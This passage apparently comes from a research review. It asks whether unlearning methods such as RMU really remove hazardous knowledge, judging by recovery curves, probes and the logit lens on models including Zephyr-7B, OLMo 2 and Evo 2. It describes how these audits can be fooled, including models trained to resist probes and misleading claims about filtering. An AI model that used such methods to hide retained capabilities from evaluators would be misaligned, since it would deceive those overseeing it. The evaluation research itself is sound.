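The model whose training data was only filtered by document recovered fastest, so slow recovery does not show that a model was merely never taught the material. The DETER model is also hard to classify as filtered or unlearned. It processed medical documents, but only in steps that made it worse at predicting them, so a developer could truthfully say that it had filtered such documents out of the ordinary training data.

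Gradient ascent during pretraining also made fine-tuning take longer when the ordinary training data still contained the medical documents. Glarou and Jaggi tested this only at 113 million parameters, and gradient ascent worked much better when combined with filtering.

A model that learned something and then lost it can take longer to relearn it than a new model takes to learn it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar, fine-tuned them on sequences that no longer used some of its rules, and then trained them on the full grammar again. For the lowest-level rules, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression of those rules. More fine-tuning made relearning slower. An artificial grammar differs greatly from virology, but the result shows that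 previously taught models don't always learn faster than new ones.

The RMU result in the table doesn't compare learned with unlearned knowledge, because RMU was applied to a filtered model that had already missed most of the medical knowledge. This model needed slightly more text than the model with filtering alone, a difference of only about one step, because fine-tuning had to undo RMU as well as teach the medicine. Rathi and Radford found the opposite order because their RMU model had learned medicine in pretraining, so fine-tuning mainly had to undo the suppression.

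In both studies, the RMU curve nevertheless started high and fell steeply early on. In *DETER*, the loss fell toward the filtered model's curve. An evaluator who saw only this fall might have reported that hidden medical knowledge was returning, when most of the change came from the model regaining its ability to process the text.

A very high starting loss is a sign of active suppression, during pretraining or afterwards, but a poor guide to how long the suppression will last. At about 1 billion parameters, the filtered model's loss on PubMed text was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 4.05 for RMU and 8.04 for DETER. Glarou and Jaggi made two versions of a small DETER model that differed only in whether ordinary training and suppression shared the running averages that guide each update. One version's starting loss was 0.47 above the unfiltered model's, and the other's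 was 10.99 above. Both then needed about 1.6 times as much text as a filtered model, because nearly all of the second version's extra loss disappeared within the first few steps.

### Why 100,000 tokens were enough

The filtered model in *DETER* matched an unfiltered one after 0.10 million tokens, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still behind after 305 million, when the experiment ended. The difference is therefore more than 3,000-fold.

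O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also measured each model's loss on medical answers when it matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text. The table shows the results at 521 million parameters, again as the difference from the unfiltered model.

| Model | Extra loss on medical answers before fine-tuning | At the match on PubMed text |
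|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The document-filtered model did not improve on medical questions. A difference of 1.54 means that it typically gave each token of a correct answer less than a quarter of the probability that the unfiltered model did. Matching the unfiltered model on text was therefore not evidence that it had learned the missing medical knowledge. The RMU model improved a great deal, but only to about the filtered model's level, as one would expect if fine-tuning removed RMU and left a filtered model.

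This suggests that if the steep fall in the RMU curve stops near the level of an unfiltered model, the knowledge was probably still in the weights, and if it stops well short of that, the model probably never had much. Neither study tested this by applying RMU to filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model and comparing the curves. An evaluator would also need a measure based on answers, since PubMed loss alone would not show the difference.

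A filtered model that starts only 0.21 behind the unfiltered model could catch up on medical papers by learning how researchers write, without learning medicine, though this explanation is partly conjecture. Most tokens in a paper are common words, stock phrases and the usual parts of a research article rather than medical facts. The unfiltered model had little practice at this style because it had trained on educational web pages and was not fine-tuned on PubMed. To test the explanation, the researchers could fine-tune the unfiltered model on the same papers and use its new loss as the target, much as Deeb and Roger retrained their original model for comparison.

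Measuring text loss doesn't always produce such small numbers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed Wikipedia's biology articles from the training data of a model with 254 million parameters. The model then needed fine-tuning on 85 million tokens of biology articles to match the loss of a model trained on unfiltered data. With a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it needed 92 million. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million.

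The Wikipedia result fits the explanation based on style. The filtered model could already predict the style of Wikipedia articles, so it had little left to learn from them except biology. The unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of these biology articles, and the filtered model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up. But the experiments differ in other ways too. Half of the fine-tuning text in this one was about other subjects, which might have slowed the model's progress.

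Several other differences may have contributed to the gap between *DETER* and *Deep Ignorance*:

- The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in *DETER*. It probably knew more about the removed subject relative to its size, which sets a higher target.
- The *Deep Ignorance* questions often turn on specialist facts that appear in few papers, whereas *DETER* tests the prediction of medical writing in general.
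- O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00002, for all their fine-tuning attacks. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest rate for each model and usually chose 0.001 for the largest. Larger models generally need lower rates, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a similar search might have shortened the recovery in *Deep Ignorance*.

Model size alone is an unlikely explanation. In *DETER*, larger filtered models needed slightly less text, from 0.13 million tokens at the smallest size to 0.10 million at the largest. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, restoring filtered knowledge took more computing in larger models, but larger models also use more computing per token. None of these experiments measured both text loss and question accuracy in a model as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*, so we can't say how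 much each difference contributed.

An evaluator can learn little from a count of fine-tuning tokens without knowing which measure was used and what target the model had to reach. Recording both text loss and question accuracy during the same fine-tuning run takes little extra effort and could show whether a model is learning the subject or only how people write about it.

### Knowledge in removable parts of a model

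Shilov and colleagues were mainly testing Selective Gradient Masking, an alternative to filtering. The developer trains a model on the unwanted subject but tries to confine what it learns about that subject to a small set of parameters that the developer can delete. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology, along with one of the 32 attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens.

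During training, articles labeled as biology could change only the parameters set aside for biology. For a sample of the other articles, the researchers switched those parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model as usual on the remaining articles. After training, they set the biology parameters to zero.

The method tolerates articles with missing labels better than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories while trying to confine Spanish to one set of parameters. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as one trained on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens. The unlabeled Spanish text had mostly changed the Spanish parameters anyway, apparently because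 the model already processed Spanish there.

The Wikipedia model had trained on every biology article, but after deletion it needed 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model, the same number as the strictly filtered model. From a recovery curve alone, an evaluator would have had no reason to think the two models had different histories. The evaluator could correctly conclude that the knowledge was gone, but not that the model had never had it. The developer could also have kept a copy of the complete model from before the deletion.

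An evaluator with the weights might notice that every layer has one attention head and 64 units whose weights are all zero. But a developer could remove these, which would leave only a slightly unusual number of heads and units. The method also made training on general subjects about 5% to 6% less efficient, which is too small a loss for an outsider to detect.

A related method can begin with a model that has already learned the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Further training on hazardous text changes only certain experts and the routers that choose among experts. Training on general text excludes those experts, and the hazardous knowledge in the others is supposed to decay. The developer can then remove the experts trained on hazardous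 text. If this form of unlearning succeeds, the result is again a model that lacks the knowledge, even though it once had it.

### Copying the outputs of an unlearned model

Developers often make a new model by distillation, training a "student" model to imitate the predictions of a "teacher". In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to separate what a model does from what its weights contain.

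Researchers trained one model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions hardly differed. An evaluator who could only read their outputs would have found it almost impossible to tell them apart. But when the researchers trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A similar experiment with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

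This is the best evidence that a recovery curve can reveal something that a model's ordinary answers don't. The two models had the same architecture and behaved nearly the same, so the difference in recovery speed must have come from what remained in the weights. The comparison worked because the researchers had a reference model that had never been taught the material, and because nobody had designed the bilingual model to resist retraining.

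Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. They then replaced the teacher with a bilingual model that had undergone unlearning. The new student gave the same answers as the unlearned model but relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

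How well a student resisted retraining depended on how well the original unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU had lowered the model's accuracy to 6.8% on multiplication and division and to 62% on addition and subtraction. With a method that trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens, accuracy was 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. The student of the RMU model resisted retraining less than the other students did, but more than the RMU model itself.

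Whether the student counts as a never-taught model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Its weights never held the full knowledge, so someone assessing the risk of misuse could reasonably treat it much like a filtered model. But treating it that way would mislead someone checking a developer's statement about training data, because the developer first had to train another model on the unwanted material.

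Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original weights to remove. They then trained the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. As α increased, the model took longer to relearn the unwanted material but also needed more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, it resisted retraining about as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing. A developer can therefore choose a recovery speed almost anywhere between those of an unlearned and a filtered model, and no particular speed marks the boundary between them.

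The results on hazardous subjects are less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied the method with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. It slowed relearning on both, but the average MMLU score fell by 4.88 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training data. A developer with more computing power might get closer to the results with Korean and arithmetic, but the researchers did not test this.

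## Reading the hidden layers of unlearned models

Recovery curves can show that two models that give the same answers have different histories, but producing the curves requires further training, and the outcome depends on the training text and settings. An evaluator who has the weights can also use a linear probe or the logit lens to search a model's activations for answers it doesn't give, without changing the model.

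### One question read in two ways

Suppose the question is which part of a cell releases most of the energy in food, and the options are (A) the nucleus, (B) the mitochondrion, (C) the ribosome, and (D) the cell wall. The evaluator writes the question and options as one prompt that ends with "Answer:" and runs it through the model. At each layer, the evaluator records only the last token's activations, because the model uses them to predict the next token, which should be a letter. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, so the evaluator gets 32 lists of 4,096 numbers each.

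The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist described in 2020, scores the four letters directly from one of these lists. The model's output layer contains its own list of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To score the letter B, the model multiplies the activations *h* by the list for B, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

score(B) = *w*(B) · *h*

The model normally does this only with activations from its last layer. The lens does it with activations from an earlier layer, such as the twentieth. If there were two activations instead of 4,096, they might be (3, 1), and the lists for A, B, C and D might be (0, 2), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −1). The scores would be 2, 4, −2 and −1, so the lens gives B, the correct answer. Repeating this for every question in a benchmark gives an accuracy for each layer.

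A linear probe also scores each letter by multiplying and adding, but it uses four new lists instead of the ones in the output layer. The evaluator adjusts these lists on half of the benchmark questions until the correct letter tends to score highest, leaving the model's own weights fixed. The evaluator then tests the probe on the other half. If the cell question is in that half and B scores highest, the reading is correct. This again gives an accuracy for each layer, and a probe that finds nothing should average 25%.

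Researchers vary this procedure. *LUMOS* (2026) adds one candidate answer to the question and trains the probe to judge whether the answer is right, with a score between 0 and 1. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) trains a four-way probe on the model's output scores, so the probe can detect only knowledge that remains at the end of the network.

The lens uses the correct answers only for scoring, so it can't learn the subject or the exam format from them. But it can find an answer only in the form that the output layer uses. The probe can find answers in other forms, but it may learn something from the correct answers used to train it. Both methods test for knowledge of a subject, whereas the classifiers of Chen, Pal and colleagues use activations to detect whether someone altered a model.

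### Low readings in models that still had the knowledge

Li and colleagues used probes when they introduced RMU in 2024, because a model might refuse a question and still have the answer in its hidden layers. They trained four-way probes on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, at every layer of the unlearned models. Accuracy on the other half was only slightly above chance. They concluded that RMU did more than superficially hide the information.

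Later that year, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, applied the logit lens to four versions of Zephyr-7B: the original, one altered with RMU, one altered with NPO, and one trained to prefer refusing hazardous questions over answering them correctly. The refusal training also lowered the model's multiple-choice score. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each altered model on ten general biology examples that contained none of the tested knowledge.

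| Version | Ordinary answers | Lens, best layer | After ten unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% | not tested |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 48.2% | 57.0% |

The lens found a good deal of knowledge in the refusal-trained model that its answers did not show. The paper's text puts this reading at 56%, higher than the figure in its table. With RMU, the lens found almost nothing. Choosing the best of 32 layers inflates the figures a little. If each layer guessed independently at random, the best one would score about 27.5%.

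The RMU model regained the most after fine-tuning and came within three points of the original, although an evaluator who relied on the lens would have ranked it as the most ignorant of the three altered models. The low readings from both the lens and the probes therefore did not mean that RMU had removed the knowledge.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) combined the two techniques. It started with the unlearned model's own output layer, as the lens does, then trained a copy of it at each layer to produce the answers the model was supposed to have lost, and tested the copies on held-out questions. Across several unlearning methods and three benchmarks, including WMDP, it found that the information mostly remained in the hidden layers, while the output layer had become insensitive to it.

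This explains how a lens can fail where a trained reader succeeds. But an output layer has many millions of parameters, while a four-way probe on Zephyr-7B has about 16,000, so a trained copy of that layer can learn much more from its training answers. A convincing test would also run the same training on a model that was never taught the facts.

### An edited model and its secret

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a small network of about 810,000 parameters until it could always complete a sentence ending in a secret number. They traced this ability to one of the network's 32 attention heads and edited that head. The probability of the secret fell below 0.00001, and the network remained good at predicting other text, but a probe could still identify the secret with an accuracy of 1.000. When they trained the edited network on the secret again, it recovered the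 ability after a single step.

Both results show less than they seem to. The network had memorized only one secret, so the probe only had to distinguish that text from others. As Rupa and Andy acknowledge, a probe can do this for any pair of texts by recognizing their words, whether or not the model has memorized either one. The relearning test did not include a model that had never been taught the secret, and such a model might also have learned one short sentence very quickly. The unedited model took two steps even though it already knew the secret, so the difference between one step and two probably means little.

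By contrast, when trained on other text, neither the edited model nor a network that started from random weights recovered the secret in 50 steps. An evaluator who fine-tuned only on unrelated text would therefore have found no difference between a model that once knew the secret and one that never did.

A second experiment is more convincing because it had a suitable comparison model. The researchers trained a similar network to complete each of nine sentence openings with a fixed ending. They then trained a probe to distinguish eight of these openings from openings without fixed endings, and tested it on the ninth. They repeated this with each opening as the test. To succeed, the probe had to find something that memorized openings have in common. Guessing would score 0.5.

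They made two altered copies of this network. They edited one with MEMIT, which changes the weights where a model stores an association. They trained the other to imitate a network that had been trained on the same openings with a new random ending each time, and so had no fixed endings to memorize.

| Model | Probability of a memorized ending | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 1.000 |
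| Edited with MEMIT | 0.00008 | 1.000 |
| Trained to imitate the never-taught model | 0.00003 | 0.922 |
| Never-taught model | 0.000007 | 0.661 |

The last two models behave almost identically, but the probe distinguishes them. This agrees with the experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a bilingual model learned to imitate an English-only one and still relearned Korean quickly. The never-taught model reaches 0.661, so only the part of the 0.922 above that is evidence of memorization.

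The probe finds a trace left by memorizing a text. It labels an opening "memorized" or "not memorized" but can't produce the ending. The trace is directly relevant to an evaluator who wants to know a model's history, but it doesn't show that a user could recover the ending. It is also uncertain whether such a trace exists for scientific knowledge, which a model learns from many differently worded documents.

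### Forgotten classes in image models

Researchers have found similar traces in image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as birds or trucks. Unlearning makes the classifier stop recognizing one class. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that many methods do this mainly by breaking the link between the last hidden layer and the output layer. A linear probe on the hidden features still recovers nearly the original accuracy. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested seven methods and found that, for several of them, a probe could still recognize a class that the model's own output never identified correctly.

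These probes are trained on labeled pictures of the forgotten class, so a high reading is less surprising. A model trained without a bird class may still have learned to detect wings, beaks and feathers from other pictures, and a probe can learn to combine those features to identify birds. *Erased, but Not Gone* therefore used a model retrained without the forgotten class as a baseline.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on an image model. They copied the original model's features for a class into the middle layers of the unlearned model. If the unlearned model recognized the class again, they counted the knowledge as suppressed instead of deleted. Most methods failed this test. One method had reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, but copying in the original features restored accuracy to 100%.

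One of the 12 methods took the pretrained model and trained it again without the bird pictures. After the researchers copied in the original model's features, the retrained model recognized 96% to 100% of the birds, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to useful features the model had already learned from the broad image collection used in pretraining. The test also adds outside information, because the inserted values come from a model that can recognize the birds, and the researchers amplified them tenfold. An evaluator who treated successful restoration as proof of suppression could have wrongly accused a developer who had left out the pictures.

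These results carry over only partly to language models. A model shown a picture of a bird can pass on what a probe needs from the picture itself, without having stored anything about the class. But when a question asks for a date and neither the question nor the answer options indicate the answer, a probe that picks the right date for new questions must be using something the model stored.

### When a probe learns the task itself

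A probe can score well without detecting the model's knowledge. A four-way probe on Zephyr-7B has 16,384 adjustable numbers, but half of the WMDP biology set provides only about 636 training questions. The probe can almost always fit all of them, even with random letters in place of the correct answers. High accuracy on the training questions is therefore not evidence that the model has the knowledge, and the evaluator has to test the probe on other questions.

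A control task can show how high a reading may rise by luck. The evaluator trains the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to the model's knowledge, such as shuffled answers. Rupa and Andy, who credit this control to Hewitt and Liang (2019), used it on Pythia-70M, a small public language model, with only seven memorized texts. They counted a reading of 0.1 as 0.9, because reversing a consistently wrong probe makes it consistently right. With shuffled labels, the best layer still reached about 0.93 in one run out of 20. A reading of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence on so few texts, though it would be very strong evidence on a thousand.

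A control probe trained on shuffled answers doesn't reveal every shortcut. A probe trained on the real answers to the WMDP biology questions could learn to pick the longest option and score well above 25% on new questions, even in a model that knows no biology. Shuffling also removes the link between length and correctness, so the control would score 25%, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the difference to hazardous knowledge.

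To detect this kind of shortcut, the evaluator needs a comparison in which the probe can still use it. Rupa and Andy wrote two paraphrases of each memorized text, neither of which the model had memorized, and trained a probe to tell the paraphrases apart. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B, this probe reached an accuracy of about 0.8, so differences in wording alone could produce a high score. Rupa and Andy counted only the accuracy above this level as evidence of memorization.

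They also ran the whole procedure on an untrained copy of Pythia-70M with random weights. Averaged over the layers, the trained model scored 0.323 above the paraphrase control and the untrained copy scored 0.188 above it, so more than half of the apparent memorization appeared in a model that could not have memorized anything. The two models differed mainly in their deeper layers. In the last layer, the untrained copy scored slightly below the control, while the trained model was still 0.241 above it.

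Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why untrained networks can do so well. A network with random weights mixes its inputs in many different ways, and a weighted sum of enough of these mixtures can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In one simulation, they passed the two coordinates of a point through a random network and trained a linear probe to recover them. When the network had about 100 hidden units, the probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network.

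They propose three further tests, which they tried on simulated data and vision models. The first predicts the activations from the known factors, instead of the reverse, and measures how much of the variation in the activations those factors explain. In the simulation, they explained about 20% for a wide random network and 99% for a network trained with a setting that favors simple representations. The second checks whether the main directions in which the activations vary correspond to the known factors. In the third, the researchers train the probe on pictures in one visual style and test it on pictures in another.

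For hazardous knowledge, the change of style is probably the most useful of these tests. An evaluator could train a probe on multiple-choice questions and test it on the same kind of facts written as plain true and false statements. A probe that had learned how exam writers phrase correct options should fail. The other two tests measure whether a factor dominates a layer's activations. The answer to a virology question could be present and still account for very little of the variation in those activations, so a low score would not show that the knowledge is missing.

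The simulation is also weaker evidence against factual probes than it may appear, because the random network received the coordinates as input and could not have supplied a fact missing from that input. The result does show that a probe may rely on information it can work out from the prompt, such as the subject of a question or the length of an option. The most direct way to measure how much the prompt contributes is to run the same probe on a model that processes the prompt normally but was never taught the answers.

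### Why a reading at chance is weak evidence

A probe can also miss knowledge that a model has. After RMU, the later layers keep their original weights but can't properly process the oversized activations they receive on hazardous text, so they never compute the answer. A probe reads only what the model computes for a given prompt, so it may find nothing even though the facts remain in the weights. Łucki and colleagues confirmed that the later layers still worked by removing RMU's effect from the activations at the three early layers it had altered. The model's accuracy returned to its original level without any change to the weights.

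Prompt wording can determine whether an answer appears in a model's activations. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) also found nothing useful when they probed RMU models. In a model altered with another method, ELM, probe accuracy depended on the prompt's wording. The weights were the same each time, so low accuracy with one wording did not show that the knowledge was missing.

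An answer can also be present in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose a layer represents "true" by giving two numbers the same sign and "false" by giving them opposite signs. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean true, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean false. No straight line separates the true points from the false ones, so a linear probe trained on many such examples would do little better than chance. A classifier that multiplied the two numbers would be right every time. Rupa and Andy saw a similar difference after training Pythia-70M to resist linear probes. At one layer, a linear probe reached 0.548 and the best of several other classifiers reached 0.789, although with only seven texts, some of the difference could be luck.

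Their training also caused a new probe at the deepest layer to misclassify every text it had not trained on, for an accuracy of 0.000. This result is more misleading because reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct, yet an auditor might take the score as complete removal. An evaluator should therefore treat an accuracy far below chance as a possible sign of information and compare it with shuffled labels, as they would a high accuracy.

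A probe that works for one kind of knowledge can fail for another. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it had memorized a new sentence, then applied a probe trained on texts the model had memorized in pretraining. The probe gave a reading of 0.5 at almost every layer, even though the model had memorized the new sentence.

An evaluator can check for some of these failures by training a second probe on the same activations to identify something that an undamaged model should represent, such as which option in each question is longest. If the second probe fails on virology questions but works on geology questions, something is disrupting the model's processing of virology, and the first probe's low reading is no evidence of ignorance. The near-chance readings from RMU models may be a sign of such disruption, because a probe on an ignorant but undamaged model should be able to use the lengths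 of the options to score above chance.

A probe reading clearly above a suitable control is good evidence that the knowledge is present, but a reading at chance should barely change the evaluator's mind. Suppose a probe rises above its control in 30% of models with suppressed knowledge and in 5% of models that were never taught it, and that the evaluator initially considers both histories equally likely. A reading above the control raises the probability of suppressed knowledge to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. A reading at chance raises the probability that the model was never taught only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or 58%. These rates are invented, but low detection rates are realistic for methods such as RMU.

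## Reading the hidden layers of models that never saw the data

The 5% in that example stands for false alarms, which are readings above the control in models that never learned the material. Researchers can measure the real rate only in models whose training data they can inspect. Two public models come with their training data: OLMo 2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, and Evo 2, which models DNA. Evo 2's developers deliberately left a large class of viruses out of its training data. Researchers have probed both models and found readings well above chance for material that neither should have seen.

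### Events after OLMo 2's training

*LUMOS* compares facts that appear in OLMo 2's training text with facts that don't, using versions of the model with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. For the "seen" questions, the researchers took passages from the training text, drawn from web pages, Wikipedia and academic papers. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote four-option questions about people, places and concepts mentioned in the passages. The researchers also counted exact matches of each name in the training text to measure how often OLMo 2 had been exposed to it.

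The "unseen" questions are about events after March 25, 2025, too late to be in OLMo 2's training data. Some come from RealTime QA, a collection of questions about the news, and the rest from Wikipedia articles on current events. A model may still be able to answer some of them from earlier information, such as an announcement made years before the event. The researchers therefore asked each question 11 times at each model size, without the answer options, and dropped any that a model got right even once. The main results use only the remaining questions.

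The probe scores how likely one proposed answer is to be right, and the study reports the average score for correct answers on test questions. A probe that has learned nothing should average about 50%, while a model that guesses among four options gets 25% right. The table covers the web questions and the current-events questions, and each cell gives the model's own accuracy followed by the probe score.

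| Model | Seen (web) | Unseen, only questions the models had failed | Unseen, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 70.1%, 83.3% | 32.9%, 64.3% | 47.5%, 80.8% |
| 13 billion | 74.3%, 82.5% | 36.4%, 59.5% | 52.6%, 82.7% |
| 32 billion | 80.2%, 78.3% | 43.8%, 51.1% | 60.5%, 83.0% |

When the researchers keep all the current-events questions, probes score 81% to 83% on facts that postdate the training, about as high as on facts in the training text. The main results leave out some of these questions, and there probes score much higher on seen facts than on unseen ones. That difference suggests that a probe can tell what a model saw in training, but most of it disappears when the omitted questions are included.

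Dropping every question that a model could answer leaves the hardest ones, so low scores on those questions are weak evidence of the effect of training. The seen questions were not filtered this way. A fair comparison would have filtered both sets or neither.

Even with all questions included, probe scores for RealTime QA are only 42% to 56%, which is 27 to 39 points below those for current events at the same model size. OLMo 2 had seen neither set of events, so exposure can't explain the gap. The current-events questions are probably easier to work out, since Wikipedia's articles cover ongoing events, many of which began before the cutoff. The models also answer more of the current-events questions correctly.

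Every unseen fact is also newer than every seen one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of missing a fact in training from the effect of reading about an unfamiliar year, with new office-holders and products. The questions about seen and unseen facts come from different sources, too. Recent news is a poor stand-in for hazardous science, because hazardous science is usually old and a filtered model has read plenty of related material.

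Because OLMo 2's training text is public, researchers could run a better test. They could look for obscure facts from before the cutoff that happen to be missing from the text, and have the same model write questions about them in the same way. If probe scores were still lower for the missing facts, age and question style could not explain the difference.

### Facts that appear only once

In *LUMOS*, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answers 54% of the questions about names that occur exactly once in the training text, but the probe score is 84%. The researchers conclude that the model stores many rare facts that it fails to express. If so, a single document that a filter misses could leave a trace that an evaluator can detect.

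The two percentages measure different things. The 54% is accuracy on four-option questions, and the 84% is the average probe score for correct answers, with a baseline of 50%. Because that average leaves out the scores for wrong answers, a probe that gave 84% to every answer, right or wrong, would produce the same figure. The researchers acknowledge that their measures aren't directly comparable, so they compare how each measure ranks the sets of questions. This doesn't help much if the probe score doesn't track knowledge. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answers 92% of questions about the most common names, but the probe score for those questions is only 72%, lower than for the names that occur once.

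In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a small classifier on the activations to score all four options and pick the highest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, as it would for the model's own answers.

| Model | Model's answers, names that occur once | Classifier's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.6% | 75.7% |
| 13 billion | 60.9% | 77.5% |
| 32 billion | 68.2% | 79.4% |

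The gap is now 22 points for the smallest model and 11 for the largest. Part of it arises because the researchers averaged over 11 replies, ten of them sampled with some randomness, while the classifier always picks its best option. Practice with the format also helps, as five worked examples in the prompt raise the smallest model's accuracy to 63% and close almost half of its gap. The rest may be knowledge that the model doesn't express, or the classifier may have learned how Qwen words its correct options.

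A correct answer about a rare name also doesn't prove that the model remembers the passage in which the name occurred. One of the study's sample questions is whether the architectural style of St. John in the Wilderness, a church in the Indian town of Nainital, is modern, Gothic, baroque or Renaissance. A model that has never read about this church but knows that the British built many Gothic churches in Indian hill towns could easily pick the right answer. The study didn't test equally obscure names that never occur in the training text, so it can't show how much a single occurrence helps.

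### Asking the model whether it is right

*LUMOS* also tested a method that needs no access to activations. After OLMo 2 answered a question, the researchers asked it whether the answer was correct. When the largest model reasoned step by step, it judged its answers correctly 83.6% of the time on seen academic questions and 49.0% of the time on RealTime QA. The researchers describe this as a collapse in the model's ability to judge itself on unfamiliar material.

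We would expect almost the same drop from a model with no such ability. The model had answered 82.4% of the academic questions and 45.8% of the RealTime QA questions correctly, so if it had simply called every answer correct, its verdicts would have been right at those same rates. The researchers note that they did not account for this balance of right and wrong answers. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore check whether the model approves its right answers more often than its wrong ones.

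### A genome model with viruses left out

Evo 2 is closer to the problem of hazardous knowledge because its developers removed data for safety reasons. It predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, as a language model predicts the next word. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on up to 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The data came from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, including all those that infect people.

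Two checks suggested that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly. The probabilities it gave to mutated versions of their proteins also showed no correlation with how well those proteins worked in laboratory experiments, though the correlation was clear for bacterial and human proteins.

A later experiment shows roughly how poor the predictions were. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as the number of equally likely letters it might be choosing from. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's median perplexity on 12 viruses that infect people was 3.83, which is very close to guessing, although Black and colleagues had shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, and this may have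 made its predictions somewhat worse.

### Probes on Evo 2

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, looked for knowledge of the excluded viruses in the hidden layers of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. One test concerned virulence, measured as the dose of an influenza strain that kills half of the mice in an experiment. They had this dose for 369 strains, trained a linear probe on the model's activations for 37 of them, and used it to predict the dose for the other 332.

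At the best layer, the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the measured values, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the probe accounts for:

0.46² ≈ 0.21

The probe therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in virulence between strains. That is far too little for reliable prediction, but more than one might expect from a model whose training data contained no influenza.

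As a baseline, Wei and colleagues ran the same probe on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model not built to read genomes. Evo 2's best correlation was 77% higher, which puts LLaMA's at about 0.26. The researchers used the best layer for each model, so both correlations are probably a little too high.

They also tested whether Evo 2 could rank mutations in viral proteins by how much they help or harm the virus. They compared its rankings with laboratory measurements of about 156,000 mutations from 16 experiments, using rank correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they are the same. They ignored the sign of the correlation and averaged over the experiments. Ranking mutations by the probabilities that Evo 2 assigned gave an average of 0.034, which agrees with the developers' finding of no correlation. A linear probe on the hidden layers reached 0.159, which was comparable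 to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses.

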